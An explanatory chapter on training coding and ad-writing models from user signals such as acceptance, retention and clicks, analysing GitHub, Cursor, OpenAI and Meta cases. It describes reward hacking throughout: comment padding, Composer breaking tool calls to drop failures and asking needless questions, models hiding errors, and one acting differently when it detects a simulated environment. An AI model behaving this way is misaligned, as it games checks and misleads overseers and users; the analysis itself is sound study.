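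If both figures are averages per suggestion shown, the 12% rise in acceptance accounts for most of the 20% rise in retained text. Dividing 1.20 by 1.12 gives 1.07, so each accepted suggestion left about 7% more text in the code, either because it was longer or because programmers deleted less of it. The new model also had 35% less delay, and a suggestion that appears sooner is more likely to be accepted, whatever its quality. GitHub does not report whether programmers finished more work.

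Counting retained characters encourages longer completions, whereas counting acceptances encourages shorter ones. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning favoured longer completions too strongly and filled them with comments, the notes in code that a computer ignores. GitHub calls this reward hacking and responded by limiting comments and penalising needless ones. GitHub doesn't specify which part of the reward caused the problem, but counting retained characters would not have revealed it, because comments add characters without breaking the code, so programmers have little reason to delete them.

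GitHub describes a training reward based on the quality, relevance and helpfulness of the code, and it uses the user measures in A/B tests to decide which model to release. Choosing models this way can also favor ones that raise a metric without helping users more, though less strongly than training on the metric does. For a related feature that predicts a programmer's next edit, GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month, and its published results show why a rate should be reported with its denominator.

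| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The last column is the product of the other two, with both treated as relative changes. The May release appears to have greatly improved the acceptance rate without increasing the number of edits accepted. Developers had complained of too many suggestions, so they probably wanted the same number of useful edits with fewer interruptions. But a company that looked only at the acceptance rate could not distinguish this from a model that had also started withholding useful suggestions.

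### Errors that users cannot see

Retention and acceptance both miss the errors that users don't notice. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. Users notice 8 of the errors and accept the other 92 answers. The company then trains on acceptance, and the rate rises to 96%. This could happen because the assistant makes fewer errors or because users notice fewer of them.

| | Wrong answers | Errors noticed | Answers accepted | Correct among those accepted |
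|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 8 | 92 | 87.0% |
| Model fixes four noticed errors | 16 | 4 | 96 | 87.5% |
| Model hides four noticed errors | 20 | 4 | 96 | 83.3% |

In general, if *e* is the share of answers that are wrong and *d* is the share of errors that users detect, then

$$\text{acceptance}=1-e\times d$$

Training can raise acceptance by lowering either number. Both changes earn the same reward, so training favours whichever appears more often in the model's rollouts. A model can hide an error without intending to deceive, for example by writing a patch that suppresses the warning message or a summary that leaves out the one case nobody tested. In the third row, users also receive 16 wrong answers that they trust, up from 12.

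The example assumes that users detect 40% of errors, and the real figure in general chat may be lower. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 user conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. Claude marked 63% as containing a failure. Of those, 79% had no overt sign of a problem from the user, 12% had a visible failure, and the rest were mixed.

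These percentages may overstate how many failures users missed, because a user who shows no reaction may have noticed the error and left. In 63% of the conversations, the user made only one request, so there was no later message in which to object. In longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. Another AI model agreed with 94% of the failure labels, but both models could be wrong. Potts and Sudhof also ran 2,000 of the old requests through four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible. The drop in the failure rate matters more than the invisible share, because no user saw the new answers and so none could react to them. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users are often experts and the code may crash. Complaints are therefore likely to be more informative from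 programmers than from people asking for medical or legal facts.

We can measure *d* directly by planting known errors. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in *To Tab or Not to Tab* with Clover, a code-completion tool they built for a first-year programming course at Temple University. Clover suggested single lines of code as students worked on one problem for up to an hour. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong, such as a line that counts down when the student needs to count up. Students who accepted such a line failed an attention check that they did not know about in advance.

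Among 55 students, the rate of accepting suggestions with Tab had a correlation of 0.73 with the rate of failing checks. Part of this correlation is built in, because a student fails a check by accepting a suggestion, so one who accepts everything fails every check. But a discerning student could accept often and rarely fail, so the correlation still suggests that many students who accepted often were not picking out the good suggestions. For these students on this problem, Tab acceptance was also almost useless as a guide to whether the finished program worked. Its correlation with the number of tests the program passed was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero in a group this small.

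The number of acceptances in Clover's logs also depends on how acceptance is defined. On average, students accepted 17.1 suggestions with Tab and left them alone, and accepted another 17.7 but edited them immediately. Counting every Tab press would therefore give about twice as many acceptances as counting only the suggestions left alone. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports a smaller difference for a tool for writing automation scripts. Users accepted 65.9% of its suggestions, but the rate fell to 49.1% when the team excluded suggestions that users later changed by half or more.

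### Checking a signal on a sample

The maker of the coding assistant can plant bugs in tests with volunteers but not in the payment code of its customers' shops, so it has to audit real traffic. Engineers judge a random sample of answers that users accepted and another of answers that users rejected or ignored, without knowing what the user did. Sampling only the accepted answers would miss good work that users turn down. Mozannar and colleagues note that even a rejected suggestion may have helped, for instance by giving the programmer an idea.

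Suppose the engineers approve 85% of the patches that customers kept and 75% of those that they deleted. Retention then carries some information, but a reward of 1 for keeping and 0 for deleting would give many good patches a 0. The company should compare approval rates for kept and deleted patches separately for beginners and experts, and for large and small requests, because a signal can work well on average but fail for one of these groups. Much of the noise may have nothing to do with quality. Mozannar and colleagues asked 21 programmers to describe what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared, such as thinking or reading documentation. They could predict acceptance with 84% accuracy using these descriptions, compared with 62% without them.

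A signal that tracks success before training may not do so afterwards, because training can raise the signal without making users more successful. The company therefore has to repeat the audit on each new checkpoint, which is expensive. In the hidden-error example, the correct share of accepted answers falls from 87.0% to 83.3% when the model hides errors. To detect this fall by the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall), engineers would have to review about 1,500 accepted answers from each version. They would also have to audit rejected answers to learn whether the total number of errors has changed. When results take months to appear, statisticians can build a substitute from earlier signals, but this requires further assumptions.

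A measure of retained edits needs an exact definition before anyone can audit it. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz define Cursor's Keep Rate as the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. This definition doesn't specify whether renaming a variable counts as removing the line, or whether a 500-line patch should count 500 times as much as a one-line patch.

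Such details can decide the result. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 854,139 lines of code in 215 open-source projects and compared people's code with code from AI agents under many combinations of reasonable choices. When the calculation treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that people modified code from Devin, Cognition's agent, sooner than human code. But lines in the same project often change together, and once the calculation allowed for that, only 3 of the 22 found a difference. People tended to leave code from agents that developers supervise more closely, mostly Copilot, alone for longer than human code, and the choices affected the size of this difference but hardly ever its direction. A company should choose its definition before it sees the results, and count a thousand surviving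 lines in one customer's project as far fewer than a thousand independent observations.

### Combining signals in GPT-5's router

If every candidate signal has a serious weakness, a company can combine several whose weaknesses differ. OpenAI did this to train GPT-5's router, which chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each request. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals that included when users switched models, how often people preferred particular responses, and measured correctness.

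Each of these three signals partly makes up for the weaknesses of the others. Someone who switches from the fast model to the reasoning model probably disagrees with the router's choice, but people who never open the menu provide no such signal. Preference rates can include those people, but may reward an answer that only sounds right. Correctness is harder to fake, but OpenAI can measure it only where it can establish the right answer. OpenAI has not published the weight of each signal or compared the router with one trained on a single signal, so the case shows how a company can combine them but not how much combining them helped.

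The router's later history shows a conflict that combining signals does not remove. In December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan, and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to expense. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* also cites a source who said slow reasoning answers had reduced the number of daily active users. Automatic switching had become an optional setting for paying customers by March 2026, according to a release note reposted in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026).

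If that source is right, return visits favoured the fast model on questions where the reasoning model would have given better answers. Combining the two measures requires deciding how many lost visits a correct answer is worth. User data cannot determine this, because it depends on the company's goals. The company could avoid setting that value by making correctness a minimum requirement. For example, the router could choose the fast model only for kinds of question that the fast model answers correctly at least, say, 95% as often as the reasoning model does. Within that limit, the company could use return visits to choose between the models.

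## Rewarding user actions directly in a live product

The simplest way to use a signal is to turn each user action directly into a reward, without a reward model. Cursor did this with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit in its code editor, and Composer, the model that drives the editor's coding agent. SpaceX completed its acquisition of Cursor in August 2026 (The Information, *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*), and the editor is now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Cursor's accounts of both training loops predate the name change.

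### A price for every suggestion

Each time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts what they will do next. It may show the prediction, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Wrong predictions are distracting, and sometimes no model could predict correctly because the code doesn't reveal what the programmer intends. A good model must therefore sometimes show nothing.

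According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, GitHub Copilot appears to have used a second, much smaller model to filter its suggestions in 2022. The small model computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when not to make a suggestion, since Tab already has a much richer representation of the code than 11 features provide.

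In the version of the reward that Cursor published in September 2025, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a suggestion that the programmer does not accept earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The expected reward for a suggestion is above zero, the reward for silence, exactly when *p* is greater than 25%. A hundred suggestions with a 10% chance of acceptance gain 7.5 from the ten acceptances and lose 22.5 from the ninety rejections. With a 40% chance, they gain 30 and lose 15. The model doesn't have to output an estimate of *p*, because training makes suggestions more likely in situations where they have earned more reward than silence.

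The right threshold depends on how much harm an interruption does. If an acceptance adds *b* to the reward and a rejection subtracts *c*, the model should make a suggestion when its probability of acceptance, *p*, exceeds *c*/(*b* + *c*). At a threshold of 25%, one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones, and at 15% it makes up for nearly six. Acceptance logs can't settle which threshold is right, because they don't record how much a rejected suggestion disrupted someone's thinking. Cursor gives 25% only as an example. Its actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for Tab's ability to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more there. Accounting for size can counter the bias towards short suggestions that GitHub described.

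The illustrative reward, summed over many suggestions, equals the number accepted minus a quarter of the number shown. Unlike acceptance rate, this total does not rise when the model withholds useful suggestions. Withholding a suggestion with a 60% chance of acceptance lowers the total by 0.35 on average.

### Why the data must be fresh

Live traffic gives Cursor the on-policy data that the policy gradient requires, because Cursor knows what the current Tab model suggested, how probable each suggestion was and whether the programmer accepted it. But these records are out of date after a single update to the model.

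Suppose Tab has a 50% chance of proposing a logging statement after a payment call, and programmers reject it nine times out of ten. An update cuts the probability of this suggestion to 30%. If Cursor trained on the same records again, the calculation would still use the old 50% and lower the probability too much. The records would also contain no reactions to whatever Tab now shows instead.

Reweighting the old records by the ratio of new to old probabilities corrects the overcounting, but it is unreliable for behaviour that was rare under the old model. If the old model made some suggestion once in 10,000 opportunities and the new one makes it once in ten, every old record of it counts a thousand times, so a handful of programmers determines the update. Cursor instead deploys the new model and records what happens. Rolling out a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step takes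 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 updates a day.

This schedule depends on Cursor's scale. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours, though it shows a suggestion for only some of them. A product with 40,000 requests a day would get about 3,300 in the same time. Scale also helps Cursor learn when Tab should make suggestions. When Tab shows nothing, Cursor can't learn whether the programmer would have accepted a suggestion, so a model that never made suggestions in some situation would never receive evidence that it should. Policy gradient methods rely on some randomness in the model's choices to prevent this. If a situation accounts for 1% of Tab's requests and the model makes a suggestion for one in a thousand of those, Cursor gets 4,000 reactions a day. The smaller product would get one every two or three days.

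### Fewer interruptions from Tab

The model that Cursor trained this way makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether the 28% is a relative change or a rise in percentage points, but they present the results as percentage improvements, which suggests a relative change. If so, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The old model's 30% acceptance rate in the table is only illustrative.

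| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 | −21% |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 | +1% |
| Not accepted | 700 | 487 | −30% |
| Total reward (0.75 and −0.25) | 50 | 106 | +112% |

Almost all of the extra reward comes from showing 210 fewer suggestions. Programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions. If the 28% increase were in percentage points, the accept rate would have gone from 30% to 58% and accepted suggestions would have risen by about half, a much more impressive result.

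Even on the modest reading, Tab probably learned to make some better suggestions as well as to filter out unwanted ones. A filter can only remove suggestions, so it would have to cut 21% of them without removing any that users would have accepted. But Cursor compared the new model only with the previous one, so the figures can't separate the effect of live training from other differences between the two. The figures also don't measure how much code each accepted suggestion contained, or whether the code worked.

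The method is hard to study without Cursor's users. *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source attempt to reproduce it with RLinf, a software framework for reinforcement learning. A modified code-editor plug-in reports a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds. RLinf's developers had too few real users to train on, so they had another language model score each completion from 0 to 10. Training raised the average score of a model with 1.5 billion weights from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a 32-billion-weight model from the same family. This shows that the training code can raise a judge model's score, but not whether programmers would have accepted more suggestions.

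### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer does longer jobs than Tab. To fix the double charge, it would search the shop's code, run commands and edit several files before replying. Developers usually train such agents in simulated environments, which are copies of coding projects on the developers' own machines. Cursor trains Composer this way too, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues note in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. In March 2026 they described a second stage of training that uses real sessions.

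Cursor's editor records how people respond to Composer's work. Its servers gather billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint and convert the responses into rewards, which the training system uses to adjust all of the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new checkpoint and deploys it if the tests show no significant regressions. The new version serves people who use Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model, and their sessions supply the next batch of data. The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release four or five versions a day. It can work this fast because most sessions are short and users respond within an hour of an edit.

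The quick turnaround keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, but the signal is still noisy and each update needs a large batch. One reason is that each request gets only one attempt. Suppose Composer succeeds on 95% of easy requests, 30% of hard ones, and 60% overall. If a success earns a reward of 1 and the expected reward is the overall average, every success has an advantage of 0.4. Using the average for each difficulty instead would give an advantage of 0.05 for an easy success and 0.7 for a hard one. These errors cancel out over many requests, but an update based on a few would mostly reflect which users had easy problems.

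### CursorBench as a release check

This check includes CursorBench, Cursor's private benchmark. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the benchmark's tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The median task description has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks, and the median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. In one task, an engineer complains that a job reports failure even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The agent has to ignore some irrelevant warnings and trace the fault through the code and server logs to a bug in a tool that translates the code. Cursor also grades code quality, efficiency and how the agent behaves towards the user.

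A fixed set of tasks is useful in a live loop because users' reactions cannot change its answers. But comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one would miss a slow decline. A drop of 0.2 points is too small to detect in one comparison, but if it happened with every release, at nearly five releases a day, the total would be about 7 points in a week. The developers therefore also need to compare new checkpoints with a fixed older version.

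They must also keep the benchmark fixed for that comparison. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench 3 but 52.2% on version 3.1. For the newer version, Cursor added problems in planning, code review and bug finding, and revised some of the grading. An independent coding index gives some support to the benchmark's rankings. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from the newsletter The Batch, reports that Composer 2.5 scored slightly below Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on both CursorBench and the index when the rival models used their highest settings.

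The private origin of the CursorBench tasks did not fully protect against leaks into training data, although the technical report presents it as complete protection. A copy of Cursor's own codebase later got into the training data for Grok 4.5 by accident, and Cursor, which trained the model with SpaceX's AI unit, withdrew its CursorBench scores, as handyai reports in *Model Drop*.

### The A/B test of Composer 1.5

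Cursor A/B tested the live training on Composer 1.5 and published three measured changes. The last two columns of the table show each change applied to an invented starting figure, assuming the changes are relative.

| Measure | Published change | Assumed old figure | Resulting new figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% | 80% | 81.8% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% | 10% | 9.7% |
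| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% | 30 seconds | 26.9 seconds |

On these assumptions, 18 more of every thousand edits would persist, and three fewer of every thousand follow-ups would be complaints. Gains of this size would matter across Cursor's traffic, though few individual users would notice them. Jackson and colleagues didn't publish the real starting figures, the number of users, the length of the test or any confidence intervals, so readers can't judge how easily chance could have produced the differences. They also didn't say how long an edit had to persist or how they identified dissatisfaction.

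The two user measures are also close to what the training rewarded. Cursor derives part of the reward from Composer's edits and describes the reward as a summary of users' responses. The A/B test is therefore good evidence that live training can improve such measures, but weaker evidence that more programmers got working code. The drop in latency also makes the result harder to interpret, because people may complain less about a faster agent.

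### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer acts through tool calls, which are structured instructions such as reading a file or running a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success on a hard task. An honest attempt then has an expected reward of −0.6. An attempt with a broken call drops out of the data, which has the same effect on the weights as an advantage of zero. Training makes honest attempts at hard tasks less likely but doesn't directly discourage broken calls, so broken calls become a growing share of the model's attempts, even if the model doesn't plan or intend it.

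The flaw also inflates the model's measured success rate. For example, a model that succeeds on 90% of 60 easy tasks and 20% of 40 hard ones has an overall success rate of 62%. If broken calls remove 30 of the hard tasks from the data, the measured rate rises to 80%, even though users are no better off. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and treating them as negative examples. The same problem exists wherever a model can affect which of its failures a company records, for instance if the company drops sessions that crash or time out.

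Composer's other exploit was to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Part of the reward came from edits, so Composer could not lose reward for code it had not written. Some clarifying questions are useful, such as when a request to fix the double charge could refer to either of two bugs. But Composer asked questions more and more often, and Cursor found that the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not intervened.

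A reward of zero for silence is reasonable for Tab, because a programmer loses little when Tab makes no suggestion. The same arithmetic does harm in Composer, because someone who has asked for a fix wants the fix, and a needless question delays it. If the rewards followed this simple arithmetic, the questions would at least stop spreading once the remaining edits were all likely to earn a positive reward. Cursor reports that a quirk in its reward function meant the incentive never reversed, but it has not described the quirk or the exact change it made to stabilise the editing rate.

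Asking a question instead of making a risky edit would also improve one of the A/B test's measures, the share of edits that persist. Suppose Composer gets 70 routine requests, where 90% of edits persist, and 30 risky ones, where half do. If it edits every time, 78 of its 100 edits persist (78%). If it asks a question on 20 of the risky requests, 68 of its 80 edits persist (85%), so the share rises even though there are fewer lasting edits. Some users would answer the question and get a good edit later, which would make up part of the loss. Cursor did not publish the editing rate alongside its A/B results, so we can't rule out that a little of the gain in persistence came from Composer avoiding risky edits.

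### Whether users catch the cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any step from data collection to reward calculation may have a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get something done and will object, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. They say each attempted hack therefore helps developers find a flaw to fix.

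Their argument is strongest for faults that a simulation creates. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which Cursor deleted a feature from a project and asked the model to rebuild it. In one, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. That shortcut isn't available when a customer asks for a new feature, because there is no earlier version to recover. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead, Federico Cassano, gave another reason to use real sessions, which is that the model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks that it does not use in production.

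Cursor's own two examples fit the argument less well. Cursor noticed the clarifying questions by monitoring the editing rate, and does not mention complaints. Users' objections can help correct a model only if the company records them and links them to the right output. With the broken calls, Cursor was discarding the sessions in which users would have objected, so their objections could not have corrected the model. If the model broke one call and then carried on with the job, users may have noticed only a short delay.

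Developers can also catch such problems in simulation. Cursor found the cache trick with AI agents that inspect training runs. While training Composer 2, its researchers also noticed that the model had begun writing long passages of reasoning in code comments and sometimes using only the command line, so they added rewards to discourage these habits. In both live and simulated training, Cursor caught most of the problems it reports by watching for changes in the model's behaviour that the reward did not explain.

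Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model. This is true by definition, but the dispute is over whether the reward does capture what users want. Live users make it harder for the model to cheat when they notice the failure and their reaction affects the reward. They don't protect against errors they can't see, such as a patch that stops the double charge but leaves customers' card details exposed.

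### What simulation still does better

Live training is the last stage of Composer's development. For Composer 2, Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trained it further on a large body of code, and then applied reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. The simulations use the same tools as the real editor, and the reward depends on whether the code is correct, concise and well written. A separate length penalty discourages wasted effort, most strongly on easy tasks.

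| | Simulated sessions | Live sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at each request | Several, for example 16 | One |
| Source of the reward | Checks on the code and on the agent's conduct | What the user does next |
| Cost of a bad attempt | Computing time | A customer's time |
| Freshness of the data | Slightly out of date | Fully or almost fully on-policy |
| Use of the processors | Nearly continuous | Long idle periods |

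Comparing several attempts at the same task removes much of the noise that makes large batches necessary in the live loop. RLinf dropped this comparison for live code completion because each request has only one response.

The last two rows of the table show one trade-off. In simulation, the model keeps producing attempts while the training system updates its weights, so a long attempt may start with one version of the model and finish with another. Cursor limits this mismatch by sending new weights to the running model, even mid-attempt. In the live loop, the processors that train the model wait while users produce the next batch, which is why Cassano called the loop "pretty inefficient."

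A more basic obstacle to relying on users alone is that a model must already be good before enough people will use it to provide feedback, so Cursor has to teach it reasoning and tool use beforehand. Simulation also lets the model try strange approaches that would annoy a customer. Dzhulgakov described live training as "the cherry on top", and Cassano hoped it would one day play a much larger role.

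The published results are consistent with that description. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, up from 44.2% for Composer 1.5, and Cursor credits this gain to further pretraining and simulated reinforcement learning in its technical report. The live loop changed its two user measures by 2 to 3%. A benchmark score and a complaint rate are on different scales, so comparing them cannot show how much each kind of training contributed. But nothing Cursor has published suggests that live rewards produced an improvement as large as the one from Composer 1.5 to Composer 2.

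Cursor has since relied more on simulation, training Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. It also added a more precise way to correct errors such as bad tool calls. When an attempt contains hundreds of calls, one mistake barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. The hint changes the model's probabilities for its next step, and Cursor trains the model to produce the changed probabilities without the hint. This targets the faulty call directly, whereas the negative examples in the live loop can only penalize the whole session that contains it.

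According to Cursor, Grok 4.5 was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers work with agents. A model can learn from such records by predicting them, without any reward for particular actions, but it then also learns to predict failed attempts. The live loop at least distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones. Cursor expects this distinction to become clearer as agents take on jobs that last for hours, when users will respond less often, but to finished work.

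## Training a reward model on clicks and reactions

Cursor can turn each user action directly into a reward because Tab handles hundreds of millions of requests a day. Most products get far fewer reactions. In Meta's chatbot, users can press and hold a response to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, and Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of messages receive one. If Meta updated its model directly from these reactions in batches of 128 responses, about seven batches in eight would contain no heart. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) say in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* that 1–3% of chat users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Towards Faithful Industrial RAG* (2026) describes a live test of a system that answers questions about advertising, in which the older version had a like rate of 0.21% and a dislike rate of 0.26%.

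A company in this position can train a reward model on old outputs and the reactions they got, then train the policy on the predicted reactions. This also suits a company that can't deploy several new checkpoints a day, or that needs weeks to collect enough clicks. The reward model scores every rollout, including several attempts at the same request, whereas a user would have seen only one of those attempts. Meta's training used about 1.3 million examples (about 10,000 steps of 128 each). Real users would have left about 1,300 hearts on that many responses.

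The drawback is that the reward model gets only the text as input, which reveals little about how a particular person reacted to it. Chang, Gomez and colleagues had 59 paid workers question pairs of chat models and choose the better answer. Reward models that used only the questions and answers predicted the choice about 55% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. A model that also used mouse movements and webcam estimates of where the worker was looking reached 64%. But no user has read the new answers that the policy writes during training, so the company has no such signals for them and must score them from the text alone.

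The reward model's predictions are also based on users' reactions to an older model, and users can't object to a new behavior until the company releases the checkpoint that has it. In Cursor's live loop, that release takes hours, but training with a reward model can reinforce a bad behavior for thousands of steps before any user sees it.

### Facebook ads that differ only in wording

Responses are easier to predict in advertising because thousands of people see the same text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model inside a Meta tool for advertisers. The advertiser types an ad, the model suggests other wordings, and the advertiser chooses up to five versions to run.

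The training data came from an older feature that let advertisers try several texts they had written themselves. It gave Meta sets of ads with the same picture, title and target audience but a different main text. Jiang and colleagues kept texts that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times and formed about 7 million pairs, marking the text with the higher click-through rate as the winner. They trained the reward model on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, the standard way to turn comparisons into scores:

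$$P(y_1\text{ beats }y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here x is the prompt, the two y's are the competing texts and r is the reward model's score. Texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a text that scores 0.5 higher than the other has a 62% chance. Training minimises the loss −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the winner's score and r_l is the loser's. The loss is 0.47 if the winner scores 0.5 higher than the loser and 0.97 if it scores 0.5 lower. Only the differences between scores matter. Jiang and colleagues also tried a model that predicted the click-through rate itself, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

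The finished reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it had not seen. That is not much better than guessing, but some of the labels are wrong. If one text has a true click-through rate of 3.1% and the other 3.3%, the worse text will be ahead by chance about 36% of the time after 2,000 showings each. Facebook's delivery system also favours texts that do well, so the two texts in a pair may have reached slightly different audiences.

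To train the policy, Jiang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far a single update can move the probabilities. The objective was

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\alpha\,\mathrm{length}(y)\big]$$

The coefficient β sets the strength of the usual KL penalty, with π_ref as the starting model. The coefficient α sets the penalty subtracted for each token, because without it the model tended to write longer and longer ads.

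Even with both penalties, the reward kept rising after the ads had started to get worse. Past a certain number of steps, the ads became repetitive or irrelevant, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the policy exploiting the reward model's errors. They chose an earlier checkpoint using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human judgements. The second model is a sensible precaution against errors that came from chance in the first model's data, but it will share any error that comes from clicks themselves, such as a bias toward sensational wording.

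Meta tested AdLlama on 34,849 advertisers in the United States for ten weeks, from February to April 2024. About half got AdLlama, and the rest got a model trained only to imitate good ads. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The published standard error implies a true gain of between just under 1% and 13%. Without statistical adjustments, total clicks divided by total showings came to 3.04% for the imitation model and 3.44% for AdLlama.

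Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, though no more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions, which seems fair. But some of the extra clicks may come from Facebook having more texts to choose from for each ad. This hardly matters to advertisers, but it makes it harder to tell how much the reward model improved each text.

### Clicks, purchases and who does the clicking

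Advertisers usually want sales. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for conversions (purchases, in their example) and say they used clicks because conversions are too sparse and noisy. At a click-through rate of 3.1%, a text shown 2,000 times gets 62 clicks. If one click in fifty leads to a purchase, the text produces about one purchase, which is too few to rank it against another text.

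Jiang and colleagues call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they counted clicks, showings, ads and variations, not sales. Sales may not have risen with clicks, because a text that makes more people curious may draw clicks from people who were never going to buy.

The second gap is that AdLlama's reward comes from strangers scrolling through Facebook, not from its user, the advertiser. The coding assistant doesn't have this gap, because the programmer who reacts to a patch also asked for it. Clicks are evidence about the advertiser's success, but they don't show whether the text keeps the tone the advertiser wanted or makes promises the shop can't keep. The advertiser must approve each text, which is a useful check, but AdLlama's reward didn't include that choice. Jiang and colleagues suggest weighting the click-through rate by the chance that an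 advertiser would select the text.

Some later systems reward outcomes closer to a sale than a click. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Baidu system that rewards ad texts for the predicted chance that someone who sees the ad will both click and convert. In live use, the share of viewers who did both was 9.19% higher than with an old production model. The system's immediate predecessor, which learned by imitation, had already raised that share by 5.25%, so reinforcement learning and the other changes added a little under 4%.

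In their ablation, they added one reward at a time. With rewards for length and format only, the predicted conversion rate was 0.128%. Adding the conversion reward raised it to 0.450%, but the score for semantic quality, which covers relevance, correctness and legal risk, fell from 0.881 to 0.658, and diversity fell by more than half. The complete system restored both, with a predicted conversion rate of 0.203%. Most of the predicted gain disappeared once the ads also had to be varied, accurate and relevant. Rewarding conversions instead of clicks is closer to what the advertiser wants, but it doesn't make the predictor any harder to exploit. *Interactor* (2026), on another search-advertising system, still uses predicted clicks, along with a check that the text agrees with the advertiser's page.

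### Shopping titles without a reward model

A company can also train on logged clicks without a reward model. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, did this for product titles at Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall because they judged click data too slow and noisy to train a predictor. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of texts. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the reward model's score with a measure of how much more likely a text is under the policy than under the starting model. Each pair consisted of a human-written title and a generated title with a higher click-through rate.

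The first attempt failed, with the new titles beating the human ones for only 42.1% of products. Most products had few views, so many of the winning titles had won by chance. Chen and colleagues then collected 500,000 pairs and ran every title in a duplicate test group with identical settings. They halved a pair's weight in training if the duplicate group didn't confirm the result, and increased it if the gain in clicks was large. The win rate rose to 60.2%, compared with 56.0% for plain DPO on the same data. Clicks rose by 4.76% in that test and by 1.11% across the whole platform, where revenue per thousand views rose by 1.02%. The revenue gain is encouraging because revenue wasn't used in training, although it measures the platform's income rather than shoppers' satisfaction with what they bought.

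### Meta's Love reactions

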